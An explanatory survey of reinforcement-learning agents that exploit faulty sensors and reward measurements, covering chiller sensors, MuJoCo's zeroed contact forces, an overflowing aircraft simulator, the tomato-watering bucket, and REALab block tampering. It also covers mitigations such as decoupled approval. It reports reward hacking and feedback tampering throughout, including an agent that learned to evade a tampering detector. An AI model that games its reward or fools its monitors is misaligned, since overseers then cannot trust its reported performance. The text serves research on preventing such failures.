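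Bohlinger and colleagues' estimate also became less accurate when the robot made jittery movements, so they filtered its commands early in training. Because this error depended on how the robot moved, it could change which gait scored best. For instance, a calculation that treats the feet as gripping the floor could register forward motion when they slide backwards on a slippery surface. The researchers describe the error as a limit on learning, not as something their robot exploited.

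### Two thermometers that disagreed

An agent that controls building equipment can benefit from a sensor error without doing anything that looks odd. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BCOOLER, which controlled the cooling equipment of two commercial facilities. Every five minutes, it predicted how thousands of combinations of settings would affect energy use and sensor readings. It then rejected those predicted to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

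One limit required BCOOLER to keep the chilled water at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor on the main supply pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach the temperature BCOOLER requested. In one period, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so when BCOOLER requested 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F. BCOOLER learned to request 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F.

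The paper lists this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered and describes it as correcting for miscalibrated sensors. Whether it was a correction depends on which sensor was wrong. In the simplest case, one is accurate and the other is off by 2°F:

| | Chiller sensor reads high | Main sensor reads low |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller reading | 47°F | 47°F |
| Main reading | 45°F | 45°F |
| Actual water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |
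| Within the limit? | Yes | No |

BCOOLER would behave identically in both cases, because it received the same readings and had no other information about the water. It saved energy in the first case by removing an unnecessary margin and in the second by supplying water that was too warm.

The paper does not establish which of these happened. One of its graphs jumps suddenly when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors, which suggests the sensors had been wrong and favours the harmless explanation. The two sensors were also in slightly different places, so their readings could differ a little even when both were accurate.

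BCOOLER used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers in two three-month trials, in which the two systems ran on alternating days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The original paper does not report how much of the saving came from the temperature adjustment.

A controller that keeps the water well below the 45°F limit can tolerate a main sensor that reads slightly low. An agent that saves energy by keeping the water exactly at the limit has no such margin. If the sensor's reading drifts down by 1°F, the agent lets the water get 1°F warmer.

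### Missed events and false events

A sensor can miss an event that happened or register one that didn't. An agent can exploit the first error when the sensor's signal lowers the agent's score, and the second when the signal raises it.

| The sensor detects | Missed event | False event |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent avoids a penalty it should receive | The agent receives a penalty it should not |
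| Success | The agent loses a reward it has earned | The agent gains a reward it has not earned |

Training favours the errors at the top left and bottom right. The vacuum's unrecorded collisions belong at the top left, and so would a numerical overflow that makes a large force read as zero. The radio, the falling robot and the wall sensor belong at the bottom right, although the wall sensor's false reading earned the reward indirectly, by opening a door. Water that was too warm would have been a missed violation. The other two errors can also distort behaviour, for example by making a robot avoid a harmless place, but the agent has no incentive to seek them out.

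To find missed events, a tester can cause the event in as many ways as possible and see whether the sensor responds. For the vacuum, that means pushing it against a wall from every side. To find false events, a tester can remove the event and see whether the reading goes away too. For example, the tester could pull the key back from the wall, switch off the PCs or tip the robot over without letting it walk.

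The second kind of test is harder to complete because there is no obvious limit to the possible wrong causes. Bird and Layzell excluded mains hum but not radio signals from computers. A person testing the wall sensor by hand might withdraw the key a hundred times without finding the precise pressure that kept the sensor active. Once training has begun, testers can look for wrong causes in the agent's highest-scoring attempts, where any that earn reward will appear more and more often.

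An auditor can therefore find false successes by checking a random sample of the successes that the sensor reported. If a fifth of them are false, ten checks will include at least one with a probability of

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89*

This method can't find harm that the sensor failed to record. To find it, the auditor has to examine periods when the log shows nothing wrong. If unrecorded collisions occur in 1% of those moments, ten random checks have only about a 10% chance of catching one. A second instrument that records continuously, such as a camera above the vacuum, is much more useful for this.

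In a simulator, the second instrument can be a few lines of code. For Wall Sensor Stack, it could calculate the distance between each block and the sensor at every step and stop the run if the sensor was active when nothing was touching it. That would catch the bug the first time it occurred, provided the calculation did not use the same faulty contact code.

The radio circuits would probably have failed a longer measurement, since their frequency was steady over 2 milliseconds but fluctuated on the oscilloscope. Requiring at least 100 millivolts, as Bird and Layzell did when they counted successful oscillators, would also have excluded the signals they saw. However, applying that requirement from the start could have recreated the original problem of having no circuits to reward. It would be safer to keep the lenient score for early generations and test the best circuits separately, inside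 a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

Comparing the cooling system's two sensors shows that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be nearly the same temperature as the water in the main pipe, and the researchers used this to detect drift. Finding out whether BCOOLER had stayed within the limit would require a third, recently calibrated thermometer in the main pipe.

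## Forces that read as zero

Two physics simulators gave force readings of zero when substantial forces were present. In MuJoCo, a software update had switched off a calculation, so the reading was zero whatever the robot did. In a 1998 simulation of an aircraft landing, the reading fell to zero only when the program controlling the landing produced an enormous force. Both faults left harmful forces out of the score, but only the one in the aircraft simulator rewarded the program for producing more force.

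### The calculation that MuJoCo stopped doing

MuJoCo simulates bodies that move and touch each other, and researchers use it to train virtual robots. OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard training tasks, uses it for Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run forwards, and Humanoid, where a two-legged robot does the same. Both tasks subtract a penalty for contact forces from the reward. Gym reads these forces from a MuJoCo variable called cfrc_ext, which holds three force values and three torque values for each part of the body.

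MuJoCo 2.0 came out on 1 October 2018. According to its list of changes, the simulator no longer called mj_rnePostConstraint, the function that fills in cfrc_ext, by default. It called the function only when a robot model contained a force-related sensor that needed the result. Anyone else who wanted the numbers had to call the function themselves.

This was a reasonable optimisation. The release ran large models up to 40% faster, partly because it skipped unnecessary calculations. But Gym's robot models evidently contained no such sensor, and Gym's code kept reading cfrc_ext. The variable stayed at zero, and the program ran without an error message.

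MuJoCo still calculated the contacts that held the robots up, so they didn't sink through the floor. Only the summary of contact forces for each body part was missing. In a later GitHub question, *Clarification on Why cfrc_ext Remains Zero Despite Nonzero Contact Forces*, a MuJoCo 3 user reported that cfrc_ext was zero for every part of a robot during collisions, while the function mj_contactForce returned a force of about 312 in the simulator's units for a single contact.

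### How users found it

On 20 June, almost nine months after the release, the GitHub user pratikac (2019) reported the problem in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. At each step, Ant gives the learner 111 numbers. The first 27 describe the robot's position and movement, and the other 84 are the contact forces on 14 bodies. In 100 runs of 1,000 random actions, those 84 numbers were always zero. The ant was touching the ground, so pratikac reasoned that some of them should not have been zero.

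Another user, AlexanderGri, found the same zeros in Humanoid and found the cause in the change list. Christopher Hesse, who maintained Gym, suggested returning to an older version of mujoco-py, the package that connects Python programs to MuJoCo. AlexanderGri proposed two ways to keep the new simulator, which were to add a force sensor to each robot model or to call the missing function from mujoco-py. Some researchers needed to simulate soft objects such as cloth, which the older simulator couldn't handle, but Hesse chose the downgrade in November 2019. He wrote that Gym's MuJoCo tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

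Many people kept using version 2, according to *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext*, a proposed change to mujoco-py that would have called the function for them. In *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, another GitHub report of the zero readings, a user argued that the issue should stay open because the forces were part of the reward.

The fault was still there in February 2022. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million random steps under MuJoCo 2.1, and all 840 million contact-force readings were zero. JamesKCS had avoided the recommended downgrade because older versions of MuJoCo had required a paid licence. Another user pointed out that a free licence was now available, and the forces reappeared under MuJoCo 1.5.

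All this testing used random actions, which are enough to reveal a dead sensor easily because any contact should change its reading. The fault still went unnoticed for months, probably because a robot that runs well earns a high score with or without a contact penalty.

### What the penalty was worth

Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation for the task in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, sets out the reward. With the default settings, it is

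*reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × ‖action‖² − 0.0005 × ‖F‖²*

The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the robot stays upright. ‖action‖² is the sum of the squares of the eight motor commands, each between −1 and 1. ‖F‖² is the corresponding sum for the contact forces, after the program has clipped each number to the range −1 to 1. No number can add more than 1 to that sum, so the largest possible contact cost is

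*84 × 0.0005 = 0.042 per step*

The whole contact penalty is about a twenty-fourth of the survival bonus, and a robot could offset it by running 0.042 metres per second faster. The penalty for motor commands can reach 4, nearly a hundred times the contact penalty.

The maximum cost in practice is even lower, because one of the 14 bodies is the fixed world. Its six values are always zero, even in a working simulator, so the other 78 values can produce a cost of at most 0.039. In JamesKCS's run of a million random steps under MuJoCo 1.5, only 54 of the 84 values were ever nonzero. If all 54 had reached their limits at once, the cost would have been 0.027. This figure is only a guide, since a trained robot might touch the ground with parts that the random one never did.

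Clipping also means the penalty barely measures how hard an impact is. The ant weighs 911 grams, so under Earth's gravity it presses on the floor with about 8.9 newtons, or about 2.2 newtons per foot when it stands on four feet. That is already above the limit of 1, so a foot that slams down with 20 newtons gives the same vertical reading as one that is standing still.

The penalty could even favour harder landings. Suppose the robot hops, and its four feet touch the floor on only one step in five. The floor must support the robot's full weight on average, so each foot must take about 11 newtons on that one step. The clipped reading is 1 per foot, the same as for standing, but it occurs a fifth as often. Counting vertical forces alone, the penalty averages 0.002 per step for standing and 0.0004 for hopping. A working instrument would therefore have had its own measurement gap in Ant, though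 the gap would have had very little effect on reward.

Humanoid may differ from Ant because it squares the forces without clipping them first. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an upper limit of 10, but it describes the limit in two ways. In the formula, the limit applies to the squared force before the weight, so the cost can never exceed 0.000005 per step. In the list of settings, the limit applies to the cost itself, which could then reach twice the survival bonus of 5. Under the second description, a force of 1,000 newtons adds a cost of 0.5 and a force of 2,000 newtons adds 2, so the penalty does discourage large forces, and losing it would matter far more than losing Ant's.

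Some later versions of Ant use the same name for a different measurement. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* clips, squares and adds the forces and uses the same weight, but it includes only the force between the torso and the floor. With only six numbers to add, the penalty can't exceed 0.003, and a foot hitting the floor hard doesn't increase it. The penalty is off by default.

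### Version 4, version 5 and a second zero

Gym's maintainers released version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks in 2022, with a new connection to the simulator. They repaired the force readings in Ant but by default left them out of both the learner's observations and the reward, because including them had appeared to make learning worse.

In December 2022 a developer, Kallinteris-Andreas, pointed out that the test behind the decision had compared two different reward functions. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces the discussion, in which a maintainer, rodrigodelazcano, agreed that the original justification was wrong and promised new experiments.

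The setting in version 4 switched the contact-force observations and the contact penalty on or off together, so a lower score with the forces switched on didn't show that the extra observations had made learning harder. The penalty alone can lower the score. A robot whose contact penalty averages 0.02 per step loses 20 points over an episode of 1,000 steps, and deleting the penalty raises its score by 20 even though it moves exactly as before.

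Humanoid lost its contact cost again in version 4, for a different reason. The Farama Foundation describes a bug that kept the cost at zero, and its version history lists the cost as removed in that version. If the cost was removed, the program had no penalty to calculate, so working force readings would not have helped.

Version 5 restored the penalty with its earlier settings. According to the Farama Foundation's announcement, the program now correctly calculates a contact cost that was "previously always 0", and the Humanoid documentation confirms that this was the cost in Humanoid. Ant's reward also includes the cost by default again. The foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date the release to 8 October 2024, six years and a week after MuJoCo 2.0.

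The announcement refers readers to GitHub for the effect on performance and gives no figure for the restored cost. It does report that training with one common learning algorithm became 5–7% faster after the developers removed observations that were always zero, such as those for the fixed world. That figure measures how much the constant inputs slowed training, not how hard the robots land.

Comparing versions 4 and 5 of Ant would not isolate the effect of the zero readings, because version 5 also stopped giving the survival bonus to robots that had already fallen and changed several other things. But version 5 made a clean test easy, because users can now choose separately whether the learner observes the forces and how heavily the reward penalises them. A researcher could train Ant with and without the observations, and with and without the penalty, then measure the impacts in all four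 combinations with mj_contactForce. If robots trained with the penalty landed no more softly than robots trained without it, the years of zero readings would have made no difference to this part of their behaviour.

### Which published results survived

The Farama Foundation estimates that these tasks appear in hundreds, if not thousands, of academic papers. In the discussion of pratikac's report, a user called DanielTakeshi asked whether readers could still trust results obtained under MuJoCo 2.0.

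Another user, tarod13, replied that comparing old and new versions of the simulator was pointless, but that two methods tested under the same version could still be compared. The newer version might even be harder, because it gave the learner less information.

DanielTakeshi then described how a false ranking could arise. In this example, one paper shows that algorithm X beats earlier methods under MuJoCo 1.5, and a later paper shows that algorithm Y beats X under MuJoCo 2.0, although X might still beat Y under 1.5.

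The missing penalty alone is unlikely to reverse a ranking in Ant unless the two methods are within 42 points of each other over a full episode. The missing observations could have a larger effect. Suppose method X makes good use of the contact forces and method Y performs worse because of them. Replacing the forces with zeros removes X's advantage and Y's handicap, which could reverse their ranking. Both papers would then be right about the conditions they tested, but the later result would not show which method is better on the original task.

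A third user, brickerino, pointed out that the version of the task and the version of the simulator are independent, so "Ant-v2" could mean a robot with working force readings or one without. A paper therefore has to name both versions. The least reliable papers are those that copied an older paper's scores for comparison and ran only their own method under MuJoCo 2.0.

The official guidance mostly supports tarod13's position. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* advises that results from versions 2 and 3 can't be compared directly with version 4 results for Ant and the humanoid tasks, but can be for the other tasks. Those include Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simpler running robots that DanielTakeshi had also asked about.

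A policy trained on the 84 zeros may not work in a repaired simulator either. In an ordinary network, the signal that adjusts a connection is multiplied by the connection's input, so a connection whose input is always zero keeps its random starting value. After the repair, the contact forces would enter the network through these untrained connections. The robot might then stumble, and the repair would appear to be the cause.

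### Indifference to impact

There appears to be no record of an agent exploiting the MuJoCo fault. The bug reports contain random actions, code and complaints about benchmarks. None describes a robot that learned to hit the ground harder because the forces read as zero.

A dead sensor should produce that result. Because the contact reading never changed, the robot neither gained nor lost anything by landing harder.

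The vacuum had to turn round to escape a penalty, because its bumper still worked at the front, whereas in Ant no movement was ever penalised for contact.

When contact forces read as zero, the robot will stomp if a stomping gait runs slightly faster than a soft one, just as it would if the reward had no impact penalty. But the faulty reading can change the outcome only when two gaits otherwise earn similar rewards. Contact costs in Ant lie between 0 and 0.042, so a working penalty could not have reversed the ranking of two gaits whose other rewards differ by more than 0.042 per step.

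So the fault probably had little effect on how the ants ran, at least through the reward. It also put no hardware at risk, since the Farama Foundation describes these robot models, made around 2012, as unrealistic. The same fault would be more serious in a project that relied on the penalty. If an engineer trained a real robot's controller in simulation with a heavy impact penalty, but the force variable always read zero, the penalty would not train the controller to land softly. A training method that enforces a limit on impact by adjusting a multiplier would shrink the multiplier in response to the zeros, and its log would show perfect compliance.

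### A force too large to store

*Specification Gaming Examples* records another case in which forces read as zero, and in this one the agents did exploit the error. In Robert Feldt's 1998 study of genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, the programs had to land an aircraft. They produced forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's calculation. The simulator estimated those forces as zero, and the programs received a perfect score.

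A perfect score for zero force implies that the fitness function penalised force, as a designer would want in order to protect the aircraft and its crew. On a real aircraft, the winning programs would have endangered both.

The catalogue credits the story to Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, so the account goes back to the person who ran the experiment. But the entry is a single sentence that leaves out how many programs exploited the fault, how large the forces were, and how the simulator stored its numbers.

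Overflow happens when a whole number needs more binary digits than the computer has set aside to store it. Eight digits can represent 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives a result that needs a ninth digit, and if the computer drops that digit, only eight zeros remain. The computer then stores 256 as 0, 257 as 1, and so on.

Take an invented aircraft with a mass of 16 units, and calculate the braking force as mass times deceleration:

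| Deceleration | True force | Stored force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 128 | 128 |
| 15 | 240 | 240 |
| 16 | 256 | 0 |
| 17 | 272 | 16 |
| 32 | 512 | 0 |

Up to a deceleration of 15, harder braking gets a worse score, as the designer intended. At 16 the score becomes perfect. Even at 17, the program scores better than one that brakes gently at 4. The measurement gap is

*gap = 256 × ⌊true force / 256⌋*

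where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If each unit of stored force costs λ, the step from 255 to 256 lowers the true score by λ but adds 256λ through the gap. The program comes out 255λ ahead for having done more harm. With a dead instrument the same step would have changed nothing.

Stopping an aircraft takes some force, so every real solution has a reading above zero, and the false zero scores better than any of them. A perfect score was physically impossible, so in principle it also revealed the fault. The same reasoning worked for Ant, since a robot can't stand on the floor without contact forces.

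### How evolution could reach the overflow

Every increase in force between gentle braking and the overflow makes the score worse. A learner that starts gently and changes its behaviour in small steps would therefore probably return to gentler braking long before it reached 256.

Artificial evolution usually begins with a varied population, and its random changes can be large. Suppose each starting program in the example picks a whole-number deceleration from 1 to 63 at random. Three of those values (16, 32 and 48) give a stored force of exactly zero. In a population of 100, the chance that at least one program starts with a false perfect score is

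*1 − (60/63)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99*

Selection then copies that program. Feldt's programs were surely more complicated than a single number, so the real odds are unknown, but the example shows why evolution can easily find a fault at an extreme value that a cautious tester might struggle to find.

A designer thinking about sensible braking has no particular reason to ask what the simulator does with a force hundreds of times too large. The loophole looks obvious in hindsight, but Lehman and colleagues warn about this reaction to their stories, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

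The result of an overflow depends on how the program stores numbers. Some formats use one binary digit for the sign, so eight binary digits can hold values from −128 to 127. A force of 128 would be stored as −128, which could turn a penalty into a reward. Floating-point numbers, which many physics simulators use, normally overflow to infinity, and an infinite force would ruin the program's score or stop the run.

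A larger number format only raises the force at which the calculation overflows. Sixteen binary digits hold values up to 65,535, so the invented aircraft would overflow at a deceleration of 4,096 instead of 16. If a program can command that much braking, the exploit returns. Discarding any run in which the calculation overflows, or capping the stored force at its maximum, is safer. A cap still makes all forces above the maximum count the same, as Ant's clipping does, but it no longer rewards the program for exceeding the maximum.

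### Other faults that depend on movement

The catalogue also includes an overflow in MuJoCo, from a 2021 study. A learning algorithm controlling the Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, exploited a reward for forward speed until the simulator overflowed. It is unclear from the entry whether the overflow raised the score or only resulted from the extreme speed, so the resemblance to Feldt's case may be superficial.

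In a 2013 experiment with evolved soft-bodied creatures, the simulator checked for collisions only at intervals, and the creatures evolved to push into the floor between checks. At the next check, the simulator pushed them out with a large force, which gave them extra energy. A body part moving at 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so faster creatures could get deeper into the floor between checks.

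In these cases, as with the block and the wall sensor in Wall Sensor Stack, only some of the agent's movements triggered the false result, so training could favour those movements. MuJoCo's zero, however, was the same for every movement.

One contact of known force is enough to reveal a dead instrument. To find an overflow, a tester has to raise the force in steps to the largest value the agent can command and check that the reading never falls. The 10 million random steps that confirmed the fault in Ant might have missed an overflow if random movements never produced a large enough force.

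| | MuJoCo contact forces | Aircraft landing |
|---|---|---|
| Why the force read as zero | The simulator skipped the calculation | The result was too large to store |
| When it read as zero | Always | Only at some very large forces |
| Effect of more force on the score | None | Could make it perfect |
| What training favours | Whatever the rest of the reward favours | Extreme force |
| Evidence of the fault | Change list and bug reports with code | One-sentence catalogue entry |
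| Evidence of exploitation | None found | Reported for the evolved programs |
| Test that reveals it | Any contact | A sweep up to the largest possible force |

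## Experiments in which agents can influence their own sensors

In most recorded episodes, nobody trained a second agent on an accurate reading for comparison. Researchers can do this easily in simulations with deliberate flaws, where a program records the true score.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes an early example, in which an agent in a small grid waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

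The drying rate shows why the bucket pays. A plant that nobody waters is still wet after *t* steps with probability 0.97ᵗ. If the agent manages to visit each plant every 20 steps (an invented figure), the average share of wet plants is

*(1 − 0.97²⁰) / (20 × 0.03) ≈ 76%*

While the agent is in the bucket, it sees all the plants as wet. If every plant starts out wet and the agent spends a whole 100-step episode in the bucket, on average about 32% of the plants are actually wet during the episode, and only 5% are still wet at the end.

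The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C tended to be unstable. Both algorithms learned to earn a high observed reward while scoring poorly on the hidden measure. The paper plots the two scores as curves but doesn't give final values, and it reports no run without the bucket.

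As the paper points out, an agent that found a sprinkler switch would also see all the tomatoes become wet and would receive the same reward. The agent can't use its experience to tell the sprinkler from the bucket, which is the same problem the robot in the shower had. One remedy would be to let the agent learn about the bucket cell from elsewhere, where its view is still accurate.

Tomato agents can also fail without tampering with their sensors. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent learned its reward function from 1,800 human-style comparisons. The learned function gave it reward every time it entered a tomato's tile, and the agent stayed on one tile. A clearer view of the tomatoes would not have helped, because the mistake was in the learned reward function.

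### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of simulated 3D worlds from DeepMind in which the agent can falsify its reward only by physically moving objects. The worlds store the reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block. At each step, a program moves the offset block to show the latest reward, and the agent reads the distance.

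If the agent moves the offset block, only the next reading is false, because the program then puts the block back. Moving the base block makes later readings false too, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position. If the agent drags the base 50 units away from the offset block, a reward of 1 reads as 51 from then on.

The agent's task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

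*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared several training methods on this task. It counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table shows the true return.

| Training method | Could the agent alter its feedback? | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
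| Ordinary reward | No | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus tampering detector | Yes | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Yes | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Yes | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Yes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Yes | 6% | 13.7 |

The top row is the control group. That agent learned from a reward it could not influence, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into blocks by accident. The other 72 percentage points in the second row are an estimate of the incentive's effect. With ordinary reward, the agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples, because moving a block changed the reading far more than any apple could.

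In approval training, a supervisor rates each action, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent tries to maximise only the next rating. It therefore gains nothing by crossing the room to get a false rating later. Kumar and colleagues' agent collected apples as intended until its route brought it next to a block, which it then picked up and carried.

Decoupling removes this remaining temptation. The program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for picking an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but a push adds 100 to whatever the register shows. Under ordinary approval, pushing reads 100 and picking reads 1. Now decouple them, with each action equally likely:

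- a question about picking gets 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 on average
- a question about pushing gets 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average

The false 100 is equally likely to appear in either answer, so picking keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that in policy-gradient training, the corruption adds noise but on average doesn't change the direction in which training moves the policy.

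The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whatever the question was. It would fail if an action could make the supervisor rate block-pushing in particular more highly, or if the register always showed the same number, because the agent could not learn from a constant reading. The Q-learning version still tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 19% without a correction that the method depends on. The researchers suspect that the network weakened this correction.

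The supervisor in these experiments was a network, not a person, and it had already learned the task from the true reward, so its ratings were close to the best possible. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, though each run was tested on thousands of episodes.

The experiment with a tampering detector most closely resembles the cases of robots that fooled their classifiers. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering and used its output as a penalty, ending the episode whenever the network put the probability of tampering above 50%. When tested on a new agent, the detector caught every episode in which tampering occurred. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected.

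Kumar and colleagues also tried imitation, replacing the reward with a demonstrator's actions, which passed through the blocks. That agent ignored the blocks and gathered apples, though less well than the demonstrator. In principle, it could have jammed the register so that the "demonstration" never changed and was easy to copy. But copying adjusts the agent's actions towards the demonstrated ones and doesn't directly reward it for making the demonstrations simpler. Uesato and colleagues report imitation agents with 8% tampering and a return of 14.0, but those agents received secure demonstrations, so their scores don't measure resistance to tampering. When demonstrations passed through the blocks, performance was significantly worse.

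### Stronger learners and partial monitoring

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether stronger learners exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

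The clearest example is a motorway with an on-ramp, where the aim was to keep journeys short but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car, which slowed the others slightly, while agents with large networks stopped it on the ramp. For example, if the car merges and all 20 cars travel at 28 metres per second, the average is 28. If it stays on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 30, the average rises to 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, even though the passenger in the stopped car never gets home.

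Every speed in that example is accurate, so the fault lies in the formula. Another of the traffic rewards is more like the vacuum example because it monitored speed only near the merge. Like a bumper that covers only the front, it was accurate for the part it covered. This reward was also among the four with an abrupt change. Pan and colleagues compare such rewards to a city that measures congestion only on its highways and so pushes traffic onto local streets.

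They varied other things besides size:

- In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the flawed and the true reward, then kept raising the flawed one while the true one fell.
- In traffic, finer control of the car's acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one.
- In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

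In these results, more capable agents did not always exploit more. Four of the nine rewards caused no such harm as networks grew. One of the four appears to be the Riverraid reward that caused harm with longer training, so longer training and a larger network need not have the same effect. Another Riverraid reward was given for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and earned higher true scores. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran, so it survived without flying.

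Agents are probably also more likely to find an exploit that is easy to carry out. Standing in a bucket is easier than tending tomatoes, and in the hypothetical vacuum example, reversing was easier than steering. An agent with poor control may never find an exploit that takes precision, such as pressing the block against the wall sensor.

### Why an agent gains by altering a reading

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, whose 2019 paper supplied the definition of input tampering, analyse these incentives with causal diagrams. A simplified one for a sensor looks like this:

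```
            ┌──> state of the world ──┐
action ─────┤                         ├──> reading ──> reward
            └──> instrument ──────────┘
```

An arrow means that changing one thing can change the next. An agent that maximises its reward has an incentive to influence anything on a path from its action to the reward. On the upper path here, the agent waters tomatoes or picks apples, and on the lower path it puts on a bucket or moves a block. Both paths lead to the reward, so nothing in the objective favours the upper one.

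As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, the incentive disappears if the agent optimises its current reward. Let *h_now* be the instrument as it works today and *h_later* the instrument after the agent has acted. An ordinary agent prefers the plan with the highest

*reward(h_later(future state))*

and the altered objective replaces this with

*reward(h_now(future state))*

The agent still predicts the future state of the world, but it scores that prediction using the instrument as it is now. Moving the base block no longer raises a plan's score, because the current register would show no extra apples. In the diagram, the arrow from the action to the instrument no longer leads to anything the agent is maximising.

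However, the agent must predict the state of the world, not only what it will see. Otherwise it will still choose the bucket, because every tomato will look wet from inside it.

The change also does not affect the upper path. The vacuum did not alter its bumper, which never detected collisions at the back, and a robot hand that hovers in front of an object has not altered the camera or the evaluator. An agent that optimised its current reward would have the same reasons to reverse or hover. Those cases need better measurement, and the diagram is most useful for separating them from cases that need a different objective.

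### Putting the change of objective into practice

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a learner that first collects experience containing no exploitation and learns to predict reward from it. Whenever a later reward differs clearly from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without, then scores both using the existing reward predictions. If the new experience would lead to behaviour that scores worse, the program discards that experience.

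The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks with ten runs each. The unprotected learners exploited the flaws, and the protected ones did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the tomato world, though, the protection worked only because the researchers supplied knowledge the agent lacked, in the form of a model of the world that the bucket didn't distort. They compare this to a person wearing a virtual-reality headset who still knows which room they are standing in.

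Two other tasks imitate faulty sensors on moving robots. The simulated Ant received a bonus of ten times its contact force when that force exceeded 400 and its speed exceeded 3.5, to represent a motion sensor that fails under hard impacts. At the threshold, this added about 4,000 to a reward for running of only a few points. A simulated cheetah earned extra reward if its front end dipped close to the ground at high speed, where an optical sensor would overestimate its speed. The ordinary learner pursued the Ant's bonus and got a lower true score than an agent that never received it.

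A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward predictions after the initial training and let the agent maximise them without screening new experience. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed badly in a sixth, where the early predictions contained errors. The seventh, the tomato task, isn't a fair comparison because only the screened learner had the special world model. Most of the protection seems to come from learning the reward before the agent discovers the exploit. When tested without any such early experience, the screened learner behaved like the ordinary one.

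That limits how useful the method would be for a real robot. The vacuum's owner could have recorded an hour of random driving, but the recordings would already include unpenalized rear collisions, so reward predictions learned from them would favor reversing. Opryshko and colleagues accept that the screen can't reject a flaw already present in its own reward predictions.

### Hiding dirt under a rug

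*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, from October 2026, uses a penalty instead. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a cell covered by a rug counts the same as a clean one. The true score counts only deliveries to the bin.

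Before any training, tests of two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts confirmed the flaw. The policy that covered all the dirt had a sensor score of 24 and a true score of 0. The policy that delivered the dirt had nearly the same sensor score, averaging 23.9, but its true score averaged 3.6.

An agent trained on the sensor for 500 episodes finished with a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0. It had covered dirt with the rug twice and delivered none. A second agent received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still holding dirt at the end of the episode. It also scored 23 on the sensor, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four units of dirt.

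The penalty works because each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered or counted as a cost:

*sensor gain = deliveries + cost*

Here the cost is the number of units covered or left in the robot's grip, which is exactly the measurement gap. Subtracting λ times the cost from the sensor gain leaves

*deliveries − (λ − 1) × cost*

With λ = 1, the agent would be training on the true score. With λ below 1, it would still gain reward by hiding dirt. The experiment used λ = 2, so the agent loses a point for each unit it hides. The exact balance at λ = 1 depends on the robot carrying one unit at a time, so that nothing is counted twice.

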